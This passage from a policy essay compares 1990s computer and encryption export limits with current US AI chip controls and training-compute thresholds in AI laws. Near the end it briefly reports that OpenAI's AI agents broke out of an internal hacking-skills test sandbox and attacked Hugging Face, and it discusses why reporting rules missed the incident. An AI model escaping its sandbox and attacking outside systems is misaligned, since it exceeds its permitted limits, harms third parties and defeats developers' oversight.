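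The response to FREAK suggests that many companies had kept the weak modes out of neglect. By March 10, the share of servers with trusted certificates that accepted export-grade RSA had fallen from 36.7 to 6.5 percent. About 14 million servers had trusted certificates, so roughly four million stopped accepting it within a week. Most of the affected servers appeared to belong to content delivery networks, companies such as Akamai that deliver other organizations' websites, so a few firms could fix a large share of them. These firms probably could not have dropped export mode so quickly if many customers had still needed it.

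Other operators were slower, and the share among the most popular domains fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent in the same week. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, soon afterwards found 512-bit export keys on 2.2 million of 22.7 million servers. Many of the keys were duplicates, so breaking one could expose several servers. In 2019, about 1.2 percent of HTTPS servers were still vulnerable to DROWN.

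The export rules created the weakness, and it lasted so long mostly because software was poorly maintained. The slow maintenance was predictable, because software companies avoid removing a feature while any customer might need it, and the January 2000 rule let them use longer keys without requiring them to remove the short ones.

### Licenses and weakened products

The computer thresholds do not seem to have left any comparable weakness. An exporter with a license shipped the same machine that American customers bought. Some buyers probably chose a smaller configuration, such as a server with four processors, to avoid waiting for a license, but that did not slow down anyone else's computer. Old machines also eventually wear out, while old code can stay in use because developers copy it into new versions of a program.

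The speed controls left legal requirements behind, including the country tiers and the reports to Congress. These still take up exporters' and officials' time, but the government can find them in public rules and repeal them. By contrast, nobody knew how many servers still accepted export-grade keys until researchers scanned the internet.

A threshold that leads companies to weaken their products can therefore do harm that a threshold leading them only to get a license or file a report does not, and that harm can outlast the rule. Any license threshold can create an incentive to weaken products. The encryption rules let companies apply for licenses to sell stronger products, but many weakened their products instead because that was much easier. More recently, chip companies have redesigned AI chips to meet export limits.

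The lasting harm also depends on what the company weakens. A slower chip mainly affects its buyer, but export-grade encryption was part of a shared protocol, so one side could expose the other by allowing weak connections.

Green goes further and concludes that encryption backdoors are "never worth it". The three studies do not establish this, because they did not estimate losses or compare them with the intelligence that the limits made possible. But they show that an assessment made in 2000, when the limits ended, would have missed a substantial part of the harm.

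## Are limits on AI chips going the way of the supercomputer limits?

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licenses to export the fastest AI chips to China. These chips do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, soon sold versions just below the limits, and Chinese firms rented faster chips located in other countries. By 2025, the Chinese company Huawei was making chips well above the limits. But developers train leading models on thousands of chips or more, and Chinese companies still get far fewer than American companies do.

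### Two limits and a way around them

The first rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), covered a chip only if it reached two limits. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second and scored 4,992 on the second measure, so officials probably chose both limits to cover it.

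The rule avoided two weaknesses of the 1990s controls. One was that exporters did not have to add up the speeds of computers on an ordinary network. The new rule required a license for many chips and computers if the seller knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer, which it defined by the combined speed of the whole system. The threshold was 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 5,100 A100s would reach the 64-bit threshold.

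The rule also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology. This mattered because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures Nvidia's chips. In the 1990s the United States needed other governments to adopt similar limits, but now it could apply its own rule to TSMC.

Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, an A100 with its links to other chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It later slowed the links on its next chip, the H100, to make the H800. Both modified chips were as fast at arithmetic as the originals. Slower links matter most when thousands of chips work on one model, but programmers can partly compensate by having the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

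### TPP and performance density

The bureau closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the limit on link speed, according to the National Law Review, so chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the links. It also renamed the speed measure total processing performance (TPP) and added a second measure, performance density.

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bit length

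Each step counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Manufacturers count both when they advertise a chip's speed, so an exporter can usually multiply the advertised figure by the bit length to get TPP. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The rule ignores the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, not counting parts made with older kinds of transistor.

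The A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Dividing that by its area of 826 square millimeters gives a density of 6.0. The table applies the same calculations to Nvidia's published figures for other chips.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Links (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
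| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 |

Since 2023 the strictest category has covered data-center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a manufacturer cut the A100 design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but would still need a license because its density would remain 6.0.

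A second category covers less powerful chips. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a note from the law firm Wiley, gives its two bands:

- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92.
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The bureau wanted to cover chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to Export Compliance Daily. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800.

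TPP has some of the faults of the old CTP formula. It measures theoretical peak performance and leaves out memory. A chip that works on short numbers can also score as high as one that works on long ones, although this is less of a problem for AI, which tolerates imprecise arithmetic much better than weapons simulations do.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also defended its refusal to give companies more notice. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it said that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile supercomputer parts and buy chipmaking equipment. Congress had also imposed a six-month wait for computers in 1997, but that wait delayed relaxations, so it kept old limits in force rather than giving buyers time to avoid new ones.

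### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia responded to the density test with the H20, which used the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but had about 15 percent of its arithmetic speed. Its TPP of 2,368 was 32 points below the first band of the second category, and its density of 2.9 was below the 3.2 required for the other band. Using so much silicon for so little speed is expensive, so the density test did impose a cost.

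But the H20 could read 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to reread the model's stored numbers for each new piece of text, and its speed is often limited by memory rather than arithmetic. The H20 was therefore poor for training but competitive with the H100 for some of the work of running models. Officials had again measured peak arithmetic when another feature, in this case memory speed, determined how useful the machine was.

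In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. The government didn't have to change the published threshold to do this, because the export rules let officials notify a company individually that a particular sale needs a license. In July it told Nvidia it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

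That December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security put the new licensing policy into effect. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such applications. It now reviews them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

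- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exports will not delay American orders.
- Shipments to China and Macau will total no more than half of those to American customers.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment before it leaves.
- The buyer screens its customers to prevent unauthorized remote use, and the exporter lists remote users in China and seven other places.

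The H200's TPP is 3.2 times that of the A100, which officials had set out to block in 2022. The 4,800 threshold remains in force, so the exporter still needs a license, but the government is now willing to grant one. In the 1990s, officials instead raised the threshold, and sales of computers below it needed no permission. The newer approach keeps conditions on each sale, but it also makes the threshold a poor guide to what China will get.

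### Renting instead of buying

A company can use chips remotely without owning them, and for years the government did not treat this remote access as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another note from Wiley, traces that position to an official opinion from January 2009, which the government reaffirmed in 2014. A data center in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a Chinese firm that was not allowed to import them.

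In 2023, officials required licenses for chips going to the overseas data centers of companies headquartered in China. The requirement did not cover data centers with other owners. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler of New York introduced a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and the House passed it.

The government acted in November 2026, during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied Chinese firms with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed. The Commerce Department had been investigating the company since 2024, and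 the Treasury Secretary said publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to it.

The new rule took effect on November 19. The Commerce Department issued it, but according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. An executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", so the "SI semiconductors" in the rule are ordinary AI chips. The term does not refer to machines more capable than people.

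The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Officials review applications case by case. A data center that was already providing such service has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future exports.

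Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million aggregate TPP. The copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile defines aggregate TPP as the sum of the chips' individual ratings, so about 760 H200s or 2,400 A100s would reach the threshold. The total includes data centers that share work over a network, even if they are far apart. CTP, by contrast, gave additional processors less weight and left out ordinary networks.

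The new limit would still let a customer train a model the size of DeepSeek's, but more slowly. DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s with an aggregate TPP of 32.4 million, 2.7 times the limit. It reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. A customer renting 758 chips of the same speed would stay just below the limit and need about five months. The rule does prevent customers from renting the far larger clusters that leading developers now use.

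Several other parts of the rule will be difficult to enforce. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media. The same chips can train a language model, so officials depend on what the data center and its customer tell them. They depended on exporters in the same way when exporters decided for themselves whether a Russian laboratory was civilian. A Chinese firm might also rent from several unconnected data centers and stay below the limit at each. The rule does cover a data center that changes customers after buying the chips, but enforcing this depends on someone noticing the change.

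The rule's second main change was to require licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The bureau threatened consequences, including import restrictions, for any country that tolerates evasion.

It also made foreign factories harder for some chip designers to use. Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required factories to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they have evidence of a specified kind that it isn't. Designers in restricted countries now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. The rule addresses a real problem, since in 2024 a research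 firm took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei.

Finally, the rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide, with different terms for three groups of countries, much like the computer tiers of 1996. Most countries would each have been allotted 790 million TPP of computing through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. The rule would also have controlled some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it was never enforced.

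John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the new rule for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years" (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). But Morrison Foerster's lawyers consider the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", which is understandable given two official opinions that renting was not an export.

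### The two bounds today

Under the 1995 Stanford study's test, a threshold should be at or above the level the target country can reach anyway, and below the level that would let it do something the US government wants to prevent.

The 4,800 TPP threshold now fails for single chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming graphics card released in October 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300. It is small, cheap and sold through dealers in large numbers, and so has most of the features that Goodman and colleagues thought made a computer uncontrollable. Like the Power Mac G4 in 1999, it is a consumer product that happened to cross a security threshold, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of around 12,500, more than two and a half times the threshold, so the lower bound for one chip is at least that high.

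The total amount of computing matters more than any single chip, however. One chip is not dangerous by itself, and a buyer who needs tens of thousands cannot collect gaming cards the way a laboratory could collect a few workstations. The table gives rough estimates for the main sources of computing available to China, with Nvidia's sales for comparison.

| Source | Chips | TPP per chip | Total TPP |
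|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output, 2025 | Up to 200,000 | 12,500 | 2.5 billion |
| H20s sold to China, 2024 | About 1 million | 2,368 | 2.4 billion |
| Smuggled chips, 2024 | About 140,000 | 15,824 | 2.2 billion |
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips, worldwide, to October 2025 | About 6 million | 18,000 | 108 billion |

The first figure comes from congressional testimony in June 2025 by Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security. Press reports a few months later suggested that Huawei would make more than that, and planned about 600,000 of its 910C chips for 2026. Industry analysts estimated the H20 figure. The smuggling figure is the middle of a range, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, that the Center for a New American Security published in 2025. The table assumes that all of these chips were as fast as an H100. The last figure comes from Nvidia, which counted each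 half of a double chip separately.

The three Chinese sources together come to about 7 billion TPP, a fifteenth of Nvidia's total. The years don't match exactly, and not all of Nvidia's customers are American, but the difference would still be large even if the estimates were considerably off. The estimates also leave out rented chips, which were legal and which nobody seems to have counted.

Whether a threshold can still be useful depends on what the government wants to prevent. Seven billion TPP is over 200 times the computing in DeepSeek's cluster, so the controls cannot stop China from training a model like V3. They probably cannot stop one very large training run either. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, among the world's largest in 2024, has an aggregate TPP of about 1.6 billion. The Chinese government could match that by concentrating enough chips in one place.

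If the aim is to keep China's total computing capacity well below America's, the level China must stay below rises as American companies buy more chips. So controls can still have an effect while Chinese capacity grows, as long as American capacity grows at a similar rate.

### James Lewis's case from history

James Lewis, a technology-policy fellow at the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that the 1990s show how the AI chip controls will end. He says buyers got around the MTOPS threshold by linking slower, uncontrolled chips, and officials had to keep updating it as chips improved. The 1990s controls also encouraged China to build up its own chip industry, which he says now ranks third in the world. He expects the new limits to strengthen China's AI industry as well.

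His point about linking chips is correct as engineering. Every large AI model already runs on linked chips, so combining slower ones is a normal part of the work. But the cost grows with the size of the job. To match the peak speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, a developer would need about 13,700 H20s. To match 100,000 H100s, it would need nearly 670,000, along with the buildings, electricity and engineers to run them. In the 1990s, a Commerce Department official thought China might need only four to ten fast computers for much of its weapons work. Replacing ten computers with linked slower ones is much easier than replacing 100,000 chips.

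Officials have had to revise the rules repeatedly, publishing at least nine changes and corrections between October 2022 and November 2026, or about one every five months. They added Macau in January 2023, rewrote the thresholds in October 2023 and corrected the text in April 2024. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to high-speed memory for AI chips. Officials issued two more rules in January 2025, another correction that February and two rules in 2026.

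These revisions had a different cause from those of the 1990s, when officials repeatedly raised the threshold because ordinary computers had reached it. The main speed threshold for AI chips has stayed at 4,800 for four years, and most of the changes closed gaps that sellers or buyers had found. Lewis is right that a numerical limit needs constant attention, but so far the changes have mostly tightened the controls, apart from the decisions on the H20 and H200.

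The third argument has more support. Chinese AI companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips have a strong reason to buy Huawei's, and Huawei can use the revenue to improve them. Officials in Beijing seemed to agree when they discouraged purchases of the H20. But China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before 2022, so it is hard to separate the effect of the controls from plans that already existed, as it was with the Tianhe-2 and TaihuLight supercomputers. Lewis does not estimate how large the industry would have been without the controls.

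He also mentions a few successes, such as designs for military jet engine parts, where controls covered the know-how needed to build a product. Advanced chipmaking also depends heavily on know-how, so his exception may apply to it. He acknowledges that controls can make a rival's programs more expensive and its products worse, but doubts that the United States gains enough from this to outweigh the damage to its companies.

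### Why this time might be different

The small number of suppliers, which supporters of today's controls cite first, is less of a change than it appears, because American companies also dominated the market for fast computers in the 1990s. The difference is that the government now controls the processor itself. The old rules restricted complete machines while exporters freely sold the processors inside them, and any competent engineer could assemble the parts.

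Making a substitute is also much harder now. The most advanced chips need machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells them. The Dutch government has not allowed it to ship any to China. Chinese factories use older machines, which need more steps and waste more chips. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, make nearly all of the high-speed memory used with AI chips. India built its PARAM supercomputer in the early 1990s from processors it bought on the open market, but Huawei has no comparable source of advanced chips.

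The output figures support this argument up to 2025. Huawei's individual chips were good enough, but the company could make only a small fraction of what Nvidia sold, and some of its silicon came from TSMC. If Huawei made 600,000 chips in 2026, its output would rise to 7.5 billion TPP, about as much as all three Chinese sources in the table combined. That would be fast growth, but the total would still be far below Nvidia's 2025 sales.

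Smuggling is a more serious weakness. If the middle estimate is right, smugglers brought in nearly as much computing power in 2024 as Huawei produced in 2025. A headline beside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* alleged that Huang's ties to the former Megaspeed executive had enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China, which would be some 230,000 chips at about $30,000 each. The headline doesn't distinguish smuggled chips from those that Chinese firms used legally in other countries, so adding the whole figure to the smuggling estimate would be wrong. But it suggests that a single intermediary can matter as much as a change in the threshold.

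The last argument is that relative advantage matters more in AI than in nuclear weapons design. A Chinese laboratory with a 10,000 MTOPS computer could do certain weapons design work even if an American laboratory had a computer a hundred times faster. But a company or an army may benefit from having a better AI model than its rival, or from running many more copies of it. A control that only slows the rival down can therefore be useful for as long as the delay lasts.

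The obvious test of the chip limits is the gap between American and Chinese models. The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by months, less than the gap in chips would suggest. Leading developers increased the computing used in their largest training runs four- or fivefold a year up to 2024. At that rate, a developer with a tenth as much computing would be about a year and a half behind.

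Several things may explain the narrow gap between the best Chinese and American models. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from American models' answers, and they have written efficient software for the chips they have. They could also rent restricted chips abroad until November 2026. Comparing the best models also doesn't measure how many people each country can serve with them or how many experiments its researchers can run, where a chip shortage should have the most effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Still, the narrow gap is evidence against the expectation that the controls would keep Chinese models years behind.

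### What could change

Most of the differences from the 1990s depend on the current market. ASML's monopoly would matter less if a Chinese company built its own extreme ultraviolet machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had a prototype, with working chips expected between 2028 and 2030. Even without such a machine, Chinese factories could make many more chips by adding production lines with older equipment, if they were willing to pay for the waste. The controls also depend on allies. Bills in the Senate would push the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that their restrictions do not fully match now.

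Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so a model that needs thousands of chips today may need far fewer in a few years. This makes it harder to deny China a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software. It matters less if the goal is only to stay ahead of China, because American developers can use the better methods too.

A more durable difference is that buyers can't copy a chip as they copied the encryption program PGP. Someone has to manufacture each chip, so a shortage can limit how much computing a country has even after everyone knows how to design it.

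The United States could also close the gap itself. Under the January 2026 rule, Nvidia may apply to send China one H200 for every two that it ships to American customers. If American customers received 500,000, China could receive 250,000, with a total TPP of about 4 billion. That is more than Kessler's estimate of Huawei's entire output in 2025, and these exports would not require changing the 4,800 threshold.

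## Are training-compute thresholds going out of date too?

The chip limits apply to the speed of the hardware. Since 2023, governments have also set thresholds on the total number of operations a developer uses to train an AI model, usually 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP (10²⁶ is 100 trillion trillion operations). As budgets grow, more models cross a fixed threshold each year, much as faster processors crossed the MTOPS limits. But developers can now also build some of the most capable models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This is the more serious problem, because the rules don't cover those models at all.

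### What the thresholds require

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. A company training a model with more compute than that had to tell the Commerce Department about its plans, its protection against theft and the results of its safety tests. The order also covered computer clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which at full speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

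The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it considers the model just as capable.

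AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on AI transparency, safety plans and incident reports. All three laws use a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10²⁶ | Rescinded in January 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government |
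| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, rebuttable | In force | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Enacted, amended in March 2026 | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours |
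| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Enacted | Publish safety information and report incidents |

The 72-hour deadline comes from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules. California applies its strictest duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million a year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised this figure from $100 million to satisfy the bill's opponents. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions by regulation.

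New York's original law covered models derived from a larger one and exempted models whose computing cost less than $100 million. The March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's wording. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would use the same definition nationwide.

The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for these numbers. No model on the market had reached 10²⁶ when the executive order came out, so officials set a threshold for future models without knowing what those models could do. The National Research Council had likewise found no specific analysis behind the 40-bit encryption limit.

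### Counting the operations

A common estimate of the total is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

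DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold but well below the American one.

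Both companies published their figures, but most leading developers keep theirs secret. Anyone with a manual could calculate a computer's MTOPS rating, but officials have to rely on companies to say which models the law covers, because only the developer can calculate a secret model's total. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

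California also counts every "integer or floating-point" operation equally, whether it uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same time can produce a total twice as high. Vladimir Nesov puts the ratio for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at 4.4, in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the online forum LessWrong. A developer that switches to shorter numbers can therefore cross a threshold without getting a correspondingly better model. Both composite theoretical performance (CTP) and total processing performance (TPP) adjusted for the length of the numbers.

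### More models above the threshold

The research group Epoch AI keeps a dataset of notable models (those that were state of the art, highly cited or historically important). It estimates how much computing developers used to train them and extrapolates the trends. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first in the dataset trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, a doubling about every 13 months.

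The hardware for such models is spreading quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If an H100 runs at 40 percent of its peak speed and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs $14 million. Many large companies could afford either amount, though most startups could not.

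The Center for Data Innovation calls the result a compliance tax on developers whose models are far from posing a catastrophic risk. It also argues that special rules lose their focus if they cover a couple of hundred models instead of a handful.

The projection may be too low or too high. Epoch AI warns that its count will be too low once 10²⁶ operations is an ordinary total, because many models above it won't be notable and their developers may not publish enough for anyone to estimate their training compute. The projection could be too high because it assumes that developers will keep using more computing to train each model, and since 2025 some have found better uses for it.

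### Capable models below it

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says developers must divide their computing power between three uses: the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text; later training that improves particular skills; and running finished models for customers. In 2025 they did not have enough computing power to make the first stage much larger while also running the experiments that improve their methods. Many also lacked enough chips in one place to do a larger run efficiently. OpenAI could have waited another year and released a larger GPT-5, but competition pushed it to release something sooner.

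Better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given ability. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, by outside estimates. DeepSeek's V3 did better on most standard tests 21 months later with about a sixth of that. Researchers estimated that, up to 2023, the compute a language model needed for a given ability fell to roughly a third each year. If that trend continued, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, below even the European threshold.

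The Stanford test for computer limits treated the computing speed needed for a military task as roughly constant. For AI models, the training compute needed to reach a given ability keeps falling, which may matter as much as growing budgets. A fixed training-compute threshold therefore corresponds to a more capable model every year, even if developers buy no more chips.

Developers can also get a capable model without a large training run of their own. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's answers and gains much of its ability with a fraction of the computing. Other methods store a finished model's numbers less precisely or delete the less useful ones. A distilled model's training compute may be far below 10²⁶ operations even if the larger model's was above it, which is why New York's legislators at first covered distilled models explicitly.

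Some of the computing also now takes place after training, and a training-compute threshold doesn't count it. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, so its performance on hard questions depends partly on how much computing the user pays for. A customer can also run hundreds of copies of one model as a team.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that people outside it had overestimated how much computing it used to train its Claude models. He said that most of those released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some took considerably less. He accepted that publishing this would help competitors but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported his remarks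 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training. Much of the recent progress comes from one of these stages, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code at this stage (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). If McCandlish had left out reinforcement learning, the true totals might have been above the threshold, since California's law counts it as well as the original training run.

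The disclosure contradicted an expectation from the year before. Anthropic had told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, March 2025). Some later models probably were much bigger. McCandlish spoke of "most" models, and Nesov points out that this leaves room for Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. In *Model Size Scaling in 2023–2031*, Nesov had earlier estimated a leading 2026 model, probably Mythos 5, at about 1.3 × 10²⁷.

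The threshold may still cover the strongest models, but it misses others that are nearly as capable. California requires companies to publish information about each new model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company with one such model does not have to publish the same information about a model below the threshold, even if that model is better at some tasks than anything available a year earlier.

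McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expected progress to speed up as AI systems did more of the research, even if training runs did not grow much. Nesov gives an example. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods discovered in 2026 are about three times as efficient, a developer could now build an equally capable model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Another threefold improvement would reduce that to about 3 × 10²⁵.

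California's legislators partly foresaw this. They wrote in SB 53 (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of an internal test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McCandlish cited this as an incident the rules missed because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold alone.

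Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services gave a different reason at the August hearing. He said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, but he meant the kind of incident, not the model's training. The attack injured nobody, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers have to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

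OpenAI has not published training totals for the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Nesov thought the model underlying GPT-5.6 might reach about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If he was right, that model was well above the 10²⁶ threshold, and the attack was exempt from reporting only because it fell outside the law's definition of an incident. Lowering the threshold would not have changed that. If the models were below 10²⁶, California would have had to change both the threshold and the definition to require a report.

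The state has since proposed to go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 18, 2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting and for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, whatever the size of their models. The state would also require independent testing and could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency.

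Newsom raised a similar problem in 2024, when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. In his veto message, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill he signed a year later still used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the veto also blocked several duties that did not depend on the exact threshold, such as yearly outside audits, and these might have uncovered problems at OpenAI sooner.

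### The dispute over 10²⁵

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed 10²⁵-FLOP threshold on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a federal safety law. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks argued that the threshold would be about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, so it would cover developers of much less capable systems. He also argued that compliance costs would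 hurt small companies more than rich ones like Anthropic.

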